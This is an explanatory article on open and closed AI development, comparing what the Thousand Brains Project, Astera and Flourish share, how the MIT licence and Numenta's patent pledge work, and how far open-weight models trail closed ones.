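# Open and closed development of brain-inspired and general AI

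## What do "open" and "closed" mean in AI, and what is brain-inspired AI?

Open development of artificial intelligence (AI) means publishing code, methods and results as the work proceeds, under terms that let others use and change them. Closed development keeps code, methods and trained models inside the organisation and offers outsiders paid or supervised use at most. General AI, also called artificial general intelligence (AGI), is AI that can learn and perform most of the intellectual tasks people can. Every developer of general AI has to decide how open to be, as do groups that base their designs on the brain, such as the Thousand Brains Project, Astera and Flourish. Most of the public argument about openness concerns large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, but brain-inspired projects have rather different things to release.

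### The parts of openness

A developer can open some parts of its work and keep others closed. In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), the philosopher Nick Bostrom described openness as "a vector with multiple dimensions" and distinguished between openness about source code, science, data, safety techniques, capabilities and organisational goals. He pointed out that even the most open large laboratories of the time could have been more open, for example by installing webcams and microphones so that outsiders could listen to their meetings.

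In *Clopen AI*, the AI safety researcher Viktoriya Krakovna (2016) made a coarser distinction between technical information (papers, data, code) and strategic information (goals, forecasts, who sits on the ethics board). She also argued that a laboratory could publish a system's objective function, which specifies its aims, but withhold the optimisation code used to achieve them. Outsiders could then check the aims without being able to build the system.

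Later work described the parts of a trained model in more detail. In February 2024, Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, and Columbia University's Institute of Global Politics convened more than forty researchers and practitioners. The resulting paper, *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (Basdevant, François and colleagues, 2024), divides a model into datasets, code and weights. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who wants to run or modify the model needs them. Each of these parts is divided further. For example, training code is separate from the code that runs the finished model. Each piece has its own documentation, safeguards and licence. The OECD, a group of mostly wealthy market economies, also counts safety tools and computing resources, according to Digital Watch's *OECD links AI openness to innovation and economic growth*.

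Developers release different combinations of these parts. The non-profit Allen Institute for AI (Ai2, 2025) released the whole dataset behind its Olmo 3 language models, 5.9 trillion tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). The Chinese developers of DeepSeek R1 published its weights and training methods but not its training data (Smith, Patel and colleagues, 2026, *Reimagining Open Source and Openness in AI*). IBM documents how it trains its models but withholds the code, according to the analyst firm RedMonk's *The G7 on Open Source vs Open Weights*.

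| Part | An open example | A closed example |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific ideas | Google researchers' 2017 paper on the transformer, the network design behind today's language models | OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4, which left out the model's architecture, size and training method |
| Source code | Ai2's training code for Olmo | IBM's training code |
| Training data | The full Olmo 3 dataset | The data behind DeepSeek R1 |
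| Weights | Olmo 3, which anyone can download | Claude, which customers can use but not download |
| Patents | The Apache 2.0 software licence, under which contributors grant users rights to their patents on the code | Google's US patent on the transformer |
| Safety methods | gpt-oss-safeguard, a content filter whose weights OpenAI released in 2025 | OpenAI's hosted moderation service, which developers can query but not inspect |
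| A say in decisions | BigScience, a collaboration of over a thousand researchers who planned the BLOOM language model in working groups | Llama 2, for which Meta chose the data and the licence |

The transformer is both open and closed, because Google published how it works and also obtained a patent on it. Bostrom noted that a company that gives up trade secrecy to attract good researchers can still patent its work. A company can also open the patented part through a patent pledge, a public promise not to enforce patents against others, usually on stated conditions.

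Making an AI system downloadable does less to give outsiders a say in decisions than it does for other parts of openness. Smith and colleagues argue that a system's creators keep authority over its design and release even when it is open, because they choose the training data, the later adjustments to behaviour and the terms of use. They also discuss "open-washing", in which a company markets a system as open while withholding what outsiders would need to scrutinise or reuse it.

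### Open weights and open source AI

A model has open weights if anyone can download its weights, whether or not the developer has released the data and training code. Open source AI means more than that, and its most influential definition was published in October 2024 by the Open Source Initiative, the non-profit that maintains the definition of open source software. It requires that people be free to use the system for any purpose without asking permission, study how it works, modify it, and share it with or without changes.

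Those freedoms are worth little without the materials, so the definition also requires the developer to supply the following:

- the complete code for training and running the system, including the code that filtered the data;
- the parameters, meaning the weights and other settings;
- "data information", detailed enough for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system.

Data information describes all the training data, including data the developer cannot share. It covers where the data came from, how the developer selected, labelled and filtered it, and where to get whatever is public or for sale. The data itself can sometimes stay private, and people have fought over this clause more than any other. The Open Source Initiative's *The Open Source AI Definition 1.0* defends it with a medical example. A hospital cannot lawfully hand out patient records, but another hospital could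 use a good enough description to build a dataset with the same structure from its own patients. Purists reply that nobody can independently replicate a model whose data is missing. RedMonk considers both positions legitimate and doubts that any single definition can satisfy both camps.

Open weights alone let a user do much more than a closed model allows. The user can run the model on their own hardware, pick a hosting company, or fine-tune the model, which means training it further on their own data. But open weights don't let the user trace an odd answer back to something in the training. The Open Source Initiative's *Open Weights Are Good. Open Source Is Better* (2026) describes research that needs more than open weights. Scientists inserted new information into Olmo's training data and then watched the model memorise or forget it. They could do this only because Ai2 had released the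 full dataset and checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved at intermediate stages of training.

Few prominent releases go this far. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases in August 2026 and found that none supplied the data recipe the definition requires. (Mozilla prints the ten points of the older software definition beside this count, but the data requirement comes from the AI definition.) Mozilla advocates for open models, as Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* points out, so there is some reason to believe a finding that is awkward for its own side. RedMonk found much the same in a larger sample of 68 models, of which 28 were closed. Of the other 40, half had weights under an open source licence and half under a more restrictive one, and none qualified as open source AI.

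Open source AI does exist. According to the Open Source Initiative, volunteers who tested the definition before its release passed Pythia, OLMo, Amber, CrystalCoder and Google's T5, and failed Llama 2, Grok, Phi-2 and Mixtral. On 30 November 2026 Ai2 released Olmicro, which *Introducing Olmicro* (Wiggers, 2026) describes as five fully open models with between 275 million and 2.7 billion parameters. These are small research models, and RedMonk left OLMo and Pythia out of its sample because they were not competitive with the others. Full openness is therefore easy to find among research models but nearly absent among the models most people use. Half of the ten most-used models in Mozilla's data carry an approved open source licence, but the Open Source Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* (2026) warns that this does not make them open source AI.

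On 29 May 2026 the digital ministers of the G7, the group of seven large advanced economies, approved four labels for AI releases. "Open Source AI with Open Data" covers a release of everything. "Open Source AI" allows gaps in the data, but only where sharing is legally or technically impossible. This exception is tighter than the one in the Open Source Initiative's own definition, as the Open Source Initiative (2026) acknowledges. "Open Weights AI" means the weights and the code to run the model are under an open source licence, while "Weights Available AI" is for releases whose licence restricts use, for example by barring commercial use. The Initiative's definition may change. Its *Open Source AI Salons* (2026) reports on the first of a series of meetings about the definition's future.

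### The families of brain-inspired AI

Brain-inspired AI takes its architecture or learning rules from findings about how brains work. Little of a language model's design comes from the brain beyond the loose analogy of an artificial neuron. Engineers train the model on trillions of tokens of text, adjusting its billions of weights slightly each time so that it gets better at predicting the next token. Further training turns it into an assistant. After that, the weights normally stay fixed, even as the model talks to people.

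Some projects start instead from a theory of the neocortex, the folded outer sheet of the mammalian brain, which handles much of perception, language and planning. Its tissue looks broadly similar everywhere. In 1978 the neuroscientist Vernon Mountcastle proposed that one small circuit, the cortical column, repeats across the whole sheet and does the same basic job throughout. The engineer Jeff Hawkins built his Thousand Brains theory on this idea. In this theory, each column learns its own models of objects by tracking a sensor's location as it moves over them, and the columns then vote on what they are sensing. A system of this kind would learn gradually by moving and sensing, and would keep learning while in use. It does not need a large collection of text to learn from, but it also does not produce writing such as essays.

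An architecture informed by neuroscience is an ordinary neural network with an added mechanism that neuroscientists have found in brains. DeepMind's Atari-playing program of 2015 stored its past experiences and trained on random samples of them, which resembles the way a rat's hippocampus, a structure central to memory, replays the day's routes during sleep. These architectures differ from language models in degree. The training methods are often the same, and the trained weights can be just as expensive to produce.

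A connectome is a map of the connections between the neurons of a brain or part of one. In a connectome-constrained model, the wiring comes from such a map, and training fills in what the map leaves out, such as the exact strength of each connection. Measurements of a brain therefore determine most of the model's layout before training begins, whereas the builders of a language model choose a generic layout and leave the rest to training. Researchers often model the fruit fly because a large consortium published the wiring of an entire adult fly brain, roughly 140,000 neurons, in 2024.

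Whole brain emulation is a more ambitious approach that would use a computer program to reproduce a particular brain closely enough to behave as it does. A language model learns from the writing of millions of people, whereas an emulated person would have one individual's memories and habits. A wiring map would not be enough to build an emulation, because neurons also differ in their chemistry and their connections change with experience. Partial brain emulation would reproduce some of the brain mechanisms behind intelligence without reproducing a whole mind.

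Neuromorphic chips are hardware, unlike language models, which are software. On Intel's Loihi, artificial neurons exchange brief pulses, as biological ones do, and memory sits next to the circuits that compute. The graphics processors that run most language models use much of their energy moving numbers to and from separate memory. A neuromorphic project can publish its circuit designs and programming tools, but anyone who wants to make the chip still needs a chip factory.

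### Releasing weights and releasing an algorithm

The weights are the expensive part of a language model. Anyone can read how a transformer works, but very few organisations can pay for the computers that train a leading model. A developer can therefore publish much of its science and still control who uses the model by withholding the weights. If it releases them, it gives others the product of that spending. Recipients still need to invest substantially in graphics processors to adapt a large model, as Basdevant and colleagues note.

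A learning algorithm has no such barrier to copying. If a neocortex project succeeded and produced a fairly short program that could learn about the world from modest experience, most of the value would lie in the program and the idea behind it. Bostrom points out that algorithms are what economists call non-rival goods, meaning that one person's use leaves just as much for everyone else. Copyright protects the text of a program but not the idea, so anyone who reads a paper describing the algorithm can write a new version. A patent can prevent this, but it generally expires after twenty years.

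Krakovna observed that results can be hard to reproduce from a paper's description because they depend on careful tuning and on differences between computers. She considered releasing all the code of a general AI far more dangerous than sharing papers, since anyone with enough computing power could run it and it would be difficult to shut down. If a brain-inspired project publishes a paper but not its code, others will therefore need some time to rebuild the system. They will need less time if the underlying idea is simple, as much of this research hopes to show.

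A developer can't recall downloaded model weights or a published idea. But a released model's abilities stay close to what they were at release. Other people can fine-tune it, but a large improvement usually takes another expensive training run, and the developer can decline to release the next version. Other people can keep improving a published idea indefinitely and combine it with systems its originator has never seen, so a developer who publishes a powerful learning algorithm is in effect also deciding to let others build its successors.

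The contrast is clearest for the neocortex theories and weaker elsewhere. A neuroscience-informed network that costs a huge amount to train raises the same questions as a language model. An emulation would be more like weights than an idea, because its value would lie in the data from one particular brain. A cortical system that had spent years learning in the world would also have a trained state worth guarding, so its developers would face the same question of whether to release it. The counts by Mozilla and RedMonk concern trained models, so they are poor evidence of how open brain-inspired projects are. Where the product is mostly a program, an ordinary open source software licence already achieves most of what the AI definition tries to achieve through its data information requirement.

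### Non-profits and public benefit corporations

Who makes these decisions depends partly on an organisation's legal form. A non-profit has a legal duty to pursue a stated purpose and may not distribute its surplus to owners. It can pay salaries, charge for services and own companies, but it has no shares in itself to sell to investors, so very large sums are hard to raise.

A public benefit corporation is a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' interests. It can sell shares like any other company. In Delaware, where many American companies incorporate, only shareholders with a large enough stake can sue to enforce this duty.

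An organisation's legal form does not determine what it publishes. Ai2 is a non-profit that releases nearly everything about its Olmo models, but OpenAI was also controlled by a non-profit when it left the model's architecture out of its GPT-4 report.

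## Who is building brain-inspired AI, and what does each group share?

The Thousand Brains Project, the Astera Institute and Flourish all want to work out how brains produce intelligence and then build AI on the same principles. The head of Astera's AI work helped develop an early theory of the neocortex at Numenta, the company that started the Thousand Brains Project. The project itself is a small non-profit that publishes its code. Astera is a very well-funded non-profit that has promised open science. Flourish is a company that raised $500 million in June 2026 and hopes to sell AI products, though it has none yet.

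### Monty, the Thousand Brains Project's software

Jeff Hawkins founded Numenta in 2005 to reverse-engineer the neocortex and apply the results to AI. In January 2025 Numenta announced that the Thousand Brains Project had become an independent non-profit, with Viviane Clay as executive director and seven full-time employees. Numenta kept its other business, making language models cheaper to run. Hawkins sits on both boards.

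The project's software is called Monty, after Vernon Mountcastle, whose theory of cortical columns it builds on. Clay, Leadholm and Hawkins (2024), in *The Thousand Brains Project*, present it as a simple first attempt at a new kind of AI. It has three kinds of parts:

- Sensor modules turn raw input, such as a small patch of a camera image, into a standard message.
- Learning modules, which play the role of cortical columns, build models of objects and use them to recognise what a sensor is touching or looking at.
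- The motor system moves the sensors.

In *Jeff Hawkins and Viviane Clay on the Thousand Brains Theory*, an episode of The Jim Rutt Show, Hawkins compared a single column's input to a view of the world through a straw. To keep track of which part of an object it is sensing, the column needs a reference frame, a coordinate system fixed to the object. In a mug's reference frame, the handle stays in the same place when the mug turns.

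The modules communicate through the Cortical Messaging Protocol. Each message has the form (x, R, n), where x is a 3D location, R is the orientation of the surface there, and n is anything else the sensor picks up at that location, such as colour. Locations and orientations use one shared set of coordinates, centred on the body. Any device that can produce such a message can plug into Monty, so somebody with an ultrasound probe or a laser scanner only has to write a new sensor module. This makes it much easier for outsiders to contribute.

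Monty learns a mug by moving a sensor over it and storing what it senses at each location. Storing a point takes one step and doesn't alter the models of other objects. In an ordinary neural network, each update changes all the weights, so new learning can damage old learning.

Recognition is a process of elimination:

1. From its first observation, Monty generates a set of hypotheses. Each one combines an object, an orientation and a location on the object (an upside-down mug, say, with the sensor near the rim).
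2. The sensor moves, and Monty calculates where the movement would have taken it under each hypothesis.
3. Monty compares the new observation with what it has stored near each of those locations, and adjusts each hypothesis's score. A mismatch in shape can lower the score, but a mismatch in colour can't.
4. The process repeats until one hypothesis leads the others by a set margin, or until Monty runs out of steps.

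Learning modules can also control where their sensors move. If a module's two leading candidates are a mug and a soup can, it sends the sensor to where the handle should be. Several modules can vote by sharing their hypotheses, corrected for the distance between their sensors, so that they have to agree on where the object is as well as what it is.

In *Thousand-Brains Systems*, Leadholm, Clay and colleagues (2025) tested Monty on 77 household objects in a simulator. Monty learned each object in 14 orientations, then had to identify the object and its orientation.

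| Test condition | Objects named correctly | Median orientation error (when the name was right) |
|---|---|---|
| Orientations Monty had learned | 98.6% | 0° |
| Learned orientations, noisy sensors | 95.1% | 3° |
| New orientations | 93.0% | 4.5° |
| New orientations, noisy sensors | 88.1% | 6° |
| New orientations, noisy sensors, every object coloured blue | 73.1% | 7° |

The last row is the most impressive because Monty had never seen these objects in the wrong colour, and many cans and boxes are hard for people to tell apart without their labels. Voting also helped, since adding modules greatly reduced the number of steps Monty needed and left accuracy about the same. Choosing where to look added little to the simpler rule Monty already used for following curved edges, raising accuracy from 95.6% to 96.4% and cutting the median number of steps from 30 to 28.

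Leadholm and colleagues also compared Monty with vision transformers, image-recognition networks built on the same design as language models. After a single view of each object, Monty named about 50% correctly, against about 30% for a transformer trained from scratch with many passes over the same images. Guessing would score 1.3%. When the objects were introduced one at a time, Monty kept nearly everything it had learned, while the transformer overwrote earlier objects with later ones. A transformer previously trained on 14 million other images matched Monty at naming objects from few views but was worse at judging orientation. Training Monty took about 528 million times fewer arithmetic operations than training that transformer.

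Readers should be very cautious about that last number, because nearly all the transformer's operations went into the earlier training on 14 million images in more than 21,000 categories. Engineers do that training once and reuse the result for many tasks, whereas Monty learned only 77 objects.

The task was also easy in some ways. Each object appeared alone, the simulated camera measured depth, and during learning the researchers told Monty what each object was and how it was oriented. The computation needed to recognise an object currently grows in proportion to the number of objects Monty has stored, which would be a serious problem for a system that knew as many things as a person does. Leadholm and colleagues note that they did not test moving objects, objects made of other objects, actions that change the world, or learning without labels. Monty learns quickly and remembers well, but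 so far it has shown these advantages only in recognising crockery and cutlery, and it is a long way from general AI.

Work on some of these gaps has started. The Thousand Brains Project's *2025 Review / 2026 Direction & Goals* (2026) reports that Monty moved a physical sensor for the first time in 2025. It also reports substantial contributions from outsiders and the software's first users. The project's *Q2 Roadmap and Q1 Review* (2026) reports 197 merged code changes in the first three months of 2026, better modelling of objects made of parts, and a working prototype that connects Monty to MuJoCo, a physics simulator. The 197 changes include the staff's own, so they are evidence of an active project but not of a large community around it. The team seems aware of this, since its 2026 goals include a "Solutions Incubator" to encourage outsiders to build demonstrations and applications.

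### What the MIT licence and the patent pledge allow

Numenta released Monty's code in November 2024, before the split. Anyone who wants to build on it needs permission under both the copyright in the code and Numenta's patents on the ideas. The Thousand Brains Project's *Our Licence and Patent Pledge Explained* covers both.

The MIT licence is a copyright licence that gives anyone permission, free of charge, to use, copy, change, publish and sell the software. The only condition is that copies include the original copyright notice and the licence text. The licence also disclaims all warranties, so users can't expect compensation if the code fails. Users don't have to publish their changes, whereas "copyleft" licences, such as the GNU General Public License, require anyone who distributes a modified version to supply its source code on the same terms.

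Unlike Apache 2.0, the MIT licence never mentions patents, and lawyers disagree about whether it implies permission to use them. Numenta filled the gap with a pledge that has four clauses:

1. Numenta will not enforce the listed patents against anyone, provided that they and their affiliates do not assert any patents against Numenta, its affiliates or its licensees, or profit from such an assertion.
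2. If someone sues Numenta, its affiliates or its licensees for patent infringement, Numenta may use every available legal remedy, including counterclaims over the listed patents.
3. Numenta gives no warranties about the patents.
4. California law governs the pledge.

The condition in clause 1 is broader than it looks. It covers patents of any kind, including ones unrelated to AI. A threatening letter might count as asserting a patent, even though clause 2 concerns only lawsuits. A company that sold its patents to a litigation firm for a share of the winnings would probably be profiting from an assertion. A company can also lose its protection because of what its parent company did.

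A company that builds a closed warehouse robot on Monty may change the code, keep the changes secret and sell the robot without paying or telling the project. It may also patent its own improvements and enforce those patents against an unrelated competitor. It must include the MIT notice with any copy of Monty's code that it ships, but this requirement hardly applies if the code runs only on the company's own servers, because nobody else receives a copy.

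Suppose the company accuses Numenta of infringing one of the company's patents. It can no longer rely on the pledge. It can still copy the code, because the MIT licence has no such condition, but Numenta could sue over the patented ideas in the robot and ask a court to stop its sale. The company's position would be less certain if it sued another Monty user, because the pledge protects Numenta's "licensees" without defining them. The project says Numenta will use the patents only to defend the open-source community, which suggests that other users count as licensees, but a sensible company would get legal advice before suing one.

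The pledge also leaves some risks with the company. It covers only the patents on Numenta's list and gives no protection against patents that other firms hold. It also has no terms for what happens if Numenta sells its patents. A court might well hold the buyer to Numenta's promise, but the wording commits only "Numenta, Inc."

Monty's code is open, and others can build on it without publishing their own work. A company with far more money could therefore build the best version of Monty and share none of it. The project accepts this risk because it wants as many people as possible to adopt the technology, and many companies avoid code that would require them to publish their own.

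### Astera's billion-dollar programme

The Astera Institute has much more money than the Thousand Brains Project. Since it was founded in 2020, it has run an AGI research programme called Obelisk, based on the hypothesis that natural intelligence relies on computational principles that current AI lacks. It has recently expanded in two steps.

In December 2025 Astera (2025) committed more than $600 million over ten years to a neuroscience programme under Doris Tsao, who is known for showing how neurons encode faces. Tsao hypothesises that the brain builds its picture of the world from basic units and rules for combining them, much as a language builds sentences from words and grammar. Her team plans to record the activity of large numbers of neurons and work out the code. It will then try to write patterns into the brain to see whether they change perception as the theory predicts. This is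 a demanding test because a theory could fit the recordings and still fail to predict the effects of those patterns.

Two months later Astera hired Dileep George from Google DeepMind to lead its AI research. At Numenta, George had co-developed Hierarchical Temporal Memory, a theory of how the neocortex learns. Later, at the company Vicarious, he built a system that learned to solve text CAPTCHAs (the distorted letters that websites use to keep out bots) from relatively few examples. In *Dileep George joins Astera to lead its neuro-inspired AGI effort* (2026), Jed McCaleb, Astera's co-founder and chief executive, promised more than $1 billion over the coming decade. It is unclear whether this includes the $600 million for neuroscience. George's team will work on systems that plan far ahead, keep learning as their surroundings change, and work out which of their actions led to a much later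 reward. Astera plans for George's engineers to draw design ideas from Tsao's discoveries, and for the neuroscientists to draw research questions from the problems the engineers run into.

McCaleb argues for openness on the grounds that companies put nearly all their AI money into making transformers larger, so the field could get stuck improving one approach while better ones go unexplored. He thinks that progress is "better served by distributed work across the field than by locking insights away". This is a good argument for publishing ideas that few people are working on, because an idea that only one laboratory pursues can easily be lost if that laboratory closes. Its implications for a finished system are less clear, and McCaleb makes no specific commitment about code, trained models or patents. He also expects brain-like systems to be more naturally aligned with human thinking, but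 he offers no evidence for this and does not discuss whether publishing a working brain algorithm could be dangerous.

Tsao's programme has a more definite policy. Astera will share its results only outside traditional journals, to push the team towards faster and more useful publications that record the whole scientific process. A journal article usually presents a tidy result long after the work, so this policy could bring out data, methods and failed experiments much sooner. But readers will have to do more of the checking that journal reviewers would have done.

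Neither announcement names a dataset, program, model or paper that Astera has released. That is unsurprising for Tsao's programme, which had only just begun, but Obelisk was more than five years old by February 2026, and McCaleb mentioned no release from it when he set out Astera's commitment to open science. For now, Astera's openness is best treated as a promise, though a fairly credible one, because Astera has committed money for a decade and doesn't need to sell anything to cover its costs.

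### Flourish and the "core algorithm"

Thomas Reardon and Rob Williams founded Flourish in 2025. Reardon is a neuroscientist who created Internet Explorer at Microsoft and later sold Meta a company called CTRL-labs, which reads hand movements from signals at the wrist. Williams is a former Amazon executive. Bloomberg's *Startup Bringing Brains to AI Aims for $2.5 Billion Valuation* (April 2026) reported that they were looking for investors, and by early June they had raised $500 million at a $2.5 billion valuation. Amazon founder Jeff Bezos supplied about a fifth of the money, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI startup Flourish reportedly raises $500M round backed by Jeff Bezos* (2026). Other investors included GV, which is Alphabet's venture arm, and Lux Capital, where Reardon is a partner.

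Flourish's founders believe the brain runs on a "core algorithm", and they hope to find it by studying real neurons. The company plans to build its own neuroscience lab with electron microscopes, which can cost millions of dollars each, and to study cortical columns, among other things. It expects a breakthrough within five years. In the meantime, it wants to run a continuously learning model on consumer devices and is reportedly talking to a chipmaker about a processor for it.

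Flourish's main selling point is low energy use. It wants its system, Cortex AI, to run on 20 to 50 watts, according to Tech Times' *Jeff Bezos Bets On Flourish, A $500 Million Startup* (2026). A human brain uses about 20 watts, and Flourish estimates that one server-grade graphics card uses about 30 times as much, which would be around 600 watts. Cortex AI would therefore use between a twelfth and a thirtieth of the power of a single card. But a power target means little unless Flourish also says what the system will be able to do, because an ordinary laptop can already run a small language model on the same power. Flourish had not shown a working system that matched its ambitions when it raised the money, and there may be no single core algorithm to find.

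Press coverage of the funding describes investors, products and laboratory equipment. It mentions no paper, code, dataset, patent licence or publication policy from Flourish, so we must partly infer what the company keeps to itself. Its investors have paid a high price for a discovery it hasn't yet made. If Flourish finds a short algorithm, it will have strong reasons to keep it secret or patent it. It has less reason to withhold its neuroscience, because it could publish brain maps while keeping the engineering that turns them into a product, and scientists like to work where they can publish. But Flourish has made no known promise to publish, and its plans should count as closed until it makes one.

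Flourish has already benefited from other people's research. Simplify's *Flourish AI*, a profile on a jobs site, quotes an investor who traces the company's concept to MICrONS, a brain-mapping programme funded by the US intelligence community. Jacob Vogelstein conceived and led MICrONS before he co-founded Catalio, one of Flourish's investors, and his brother Joshua is a co-founder of Flourish. MICrONS researchers mapped about a cubic millimetre of mouse visual cortex and put the data online for anyone to use. A private company now hopes to profit from the approach behind this taxpayer-funded dataset. That is a normal and often desirable result of public research, but it also means that companies can use open work in closed development without sharing anything in return.

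### Public brain maps and simulators

All three groups can use a growing amount of free data. On 3 September 2026, the Howard Hughes Medical Institute's Janelia campus, Google and their collaborators published the connectome of a male fruit fly, the largest brain map by number of neurons. Januszewski and Jain (2026), in *A connectomics milestone*, report that it contains over 166,000 neurons and 125 million connections. It covers both the brain and the ventral nerve cord, the fly's version of a spinal cord, so researchers can follow a signal from the eye to the neurons that drive the muscles. Anyone can download it or explore it with Neuroglancer, a free viewing program.

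Few groups could make such a map themselves. Technicians cut the tissue into extremely thin slices and photograph each one with an electron microscope. Software then traces every neuron from slice to slice, and human experts spend years correcting its mistakes. The map of the male fly took a decade. Female fly maps were already available, and comparing them with the male map begins to show which details of the wiring vary from one fly to another, which is useful to anyone looking for general principles.

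The fly map is less useful to these three organisations because flies have no neocortex and therefore no cortical columns. The MICrONS data from mouse cortex is much closer to what Flourish needs. Google's team is also helping to map another part of the mouse brain, but mapping all 86 billion neurons in a human brain is not yet feasible. The preliminary dataset Fish Fire&Wire is also useful because it records the electrical activity of a larval zebrafish as well as its wiring, and a wiring map alone doesn't show what the neurons were doing.

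Researchers can also use open simulators. The philosophers Bradley and Saad (2025), in *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment*, list several, which work at very different scales:

- NEST simulates large networks of neurons that exchange brief pulses. It treats each neuron simply and concentrates on the network.
- The Virtual Brain, which is available through the European research platform EBRAINS, simulates the combined activity of whole brain regions.
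- OpenWorm aims to simulate a roundworm with 302 neurons, including its body.

These tools are free, but some have less permissive licences than Monty's. NEST uses the GNU General Public License, so a company that sells a modified version must give its customers the source code.

Large simulations are already possible. Bradley and Saad mention a supercomputer model of the human cerebellum, a part of the brain that helps coordinate movement. The model had about 68 billion neurons and ran 600 times slower than a real cerebellum. Yet researchers have only recently begun to simulate the roundworm's whole brain, imperfectly and for only a few behaviours. This suggests that researchers lack knowledge more than computing power. An open simulator can run whatever model its users give it, but they have to supply that knowledge themselves.

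Brain maps and simulators matter most to Flourish and to Tsao's team, who want to extract principles from real neural circuits. Monty doesn't simulate individual neurons, so the Thousand Brains Project depends more on published theories and experiments than on raw wiring data.

### Who shares what

The table shows each organisation's position on five parts of openness. An organisation marked "none announced" may have made a decision without publicising it.

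| | Thousand Brains Project | Astera | Flourish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideas | Shared in papers, documentation and videos | Promised; neuroscience results will appear outside journals | No publication policy announced |
| Code | Monty and the code for its published experiments, under the MIT licence | None announced | None announced |
| Data | Its tests use a public set of household objects, so others can repeat them | None announced, though the neuroscience programme promises to share the full scientific process | None announced; it plans to collect its own microscope data |
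| Patents | Numenta's listed patents are free to use, unless the user or an affiliate asserts patents against Numenta, its affiliates or its licensees | No policy announced | No policy announced |
| Decisions | Outsiders can propose code changes and discuss plans on a public forum; the project's leaders set priorities | Astera's leaders decide | The founders and investors decide |

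## Does open development speed up research and spread its benefits?

The Thousand Brains Project and Astera are betting that shared research moves faster than secret research. Economists have long argued about whether it does, and there is now a lot of data from language models. Open release clearly spreads AI's benefits quickly and cheaply, but it is much harder to tell whether it speeds up the research itself.

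### The economics of giving ideas away

Bostrom thinks the short-term case for openness is simple. Ideas and software are non-rival, so an existing technique does the most good when everyone can use it for free.

Suppose a new training method would save 500 large companies $50,000 each and 500 small companies $10,000 each. An inventor who has to charge everyone the same price would earn the most by charging about $50,000, which brings in $25 million from the large companies. The small companies would go without the method and lose $5 million in savings, even though letting them use it would have cost nothing. Free release would recover that $5 million but leave the inventor with no revenue. If the research cost $20 million, a company that expected to give the result away might never have started.

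Economists call making good use of existing ideas "static efficiency" and keeping up the supply of new ones "dynamic efficiency". The idea that the two can conflict goes back to Joseph Schumpeter's work in the 1940s. Bostrom argues that openness could be worthwhile even if it slowed progress slightly, but that a large slowdown would outweigh the gains, especially over long periods. Openness might not slow progress at all, because companies would no longer have to negotiate over overlapping patents and researchers at different companies would duplicate less of each other's work. He doubts that there is a general answer to how a law or custom pushing every developer towards openness would affect progress.

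The case for openness is stronger when one developer chooses to be more open than its competitors. The competitors can use the released work, and they still have reasons to invest because they keep their own patents and secrets. Bostrom mentions one exception, a 2003 model by the economist Gilles Saint-Paul in which a philanthropist's free inventions drive out so much commercial research that growth falls. Bostrom still finds it plausible that a philanthropic funder would speed up progress more by publishing, at least if the research is theoretical or improves methods and doesn't compete directly with a commercial product.

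The case for openness also depends on faster progress being good. Bostrom thinks it is in the short and medium term, because AI could bring large gains across the economy and might, for example, prevent many of the roughly 1.2 million deaths a year on the world's roads. He is less optimistic about the long term, because openness could make a race to general AI more dangerous. The gains from free software may also be uneven, because people on low incomes can get it without paying but still need the hardware and skill to use it.

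### Why companies publish anyway

Companies publish a great deal of AI research without being forced to, so there must be something in it for them. Bostrom gives several explanations:

- Good researchers want to publish because it builds their reputation, so a secretive company finds it harder to hire them. This matters most for talented young people who have yet to make their name.
- A company that does original research gets better at understanding and using everyone else's. Economists call this "absorptive capacity".
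- The company may sell something that becomes more valuable when the idea spreads. A software firm can give away a program and charge for support.
- Copying takes time, so the originator has a head start even without legal protection.

These motives favour selective openness. For example, a company can attract customers with a free model and charge for a better one. Foster (2025) calls this "strategic market openness" in *Openness in AI and downstream governance*. In his list of major open models, Google's Gemma and OpenAI's gpt-oss are lightweight versions of the companies' main models, and xAI's Grok-1 was already out of date on release.

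### How far open models trail closed ones

If a closed developer's lead is short, new abilities soon reach everyone, but the developer has less time to earn back what it spent.

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured how far open-weight models trail closed ones using the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, which scores models from different years on a common scale. For each open-weight model, he counted the days between the release of the first publicly available closed model with at least the same score and the release of the open model's weights. Moonshot, a Chinese company, released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which scored 337, on 4 November 2026, 64 days after Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level. By 3 December the gap had grown to 93 days because no better open model had appeared. The best closed model at that point, Claude Fable 5.2, scored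 368. The lag grows by a day every day and drops when a strong open model comes out. Several of the flagship models Raschka tracked were two to six months behind at launch.

The research group Epoch AI estimates that open models have lagged closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026, using an index that combines results from many tests. Its earlier estimate was three months, so open models do not seem to be steadily closing the gap. The score for any single model is rough. Epoch AI's range for Kimi K2.6, for example, runs from about 148 to 159 points, wider than the average 8-point gap between open and closed models.

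Mozilla estimated a similar lag for open models, about 4.4 months, from different data. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, estimates the length of task that a model can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. Mozilla fitted trends to METR's results for open and closed models. The task length for closed models doubled about every 5.5 months, so a 4.4-month lag means that they could handle tasks about 2^(4.4/5.5) = 1.74 times as long as open models could. When the best closed model could manage a 12-hour task, the best open models would have managed tasks of about seven hours.

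These averages may understate how far open models lag behind closed ones. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 tests and reports a lag of four to six months on the public tests but eight to ten months on the private ones. Developers can train on the questions in a public test, deliberately or by accident, so the private results are probably a better guide to how well a model handles unfamiliar work. The lag also varies by subject. Barry found in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that the best open model for cybersecurity tasks, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, matched the closed models of six to seven months earlier. All these comparisons leave out models that closed laboratories have built but not released.

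Estimates of the lag can differ even for the same model. The consultancy SemiAnalysis found that DeepSeek V3 roughly matched GPT-4o in December 2024, about seven months after OpenAI announced GPT-4o. *How far behind is open-source AI?* uses a different index, matches DeepSeek V3 with an older model, Claude 3 Opus, and gives a lag of 9.8 months. About four months is a fair summary of the lag in general abilities in 2026, but the estimates are too imprecise to support an argument that depends on whether the lag is three months or five.

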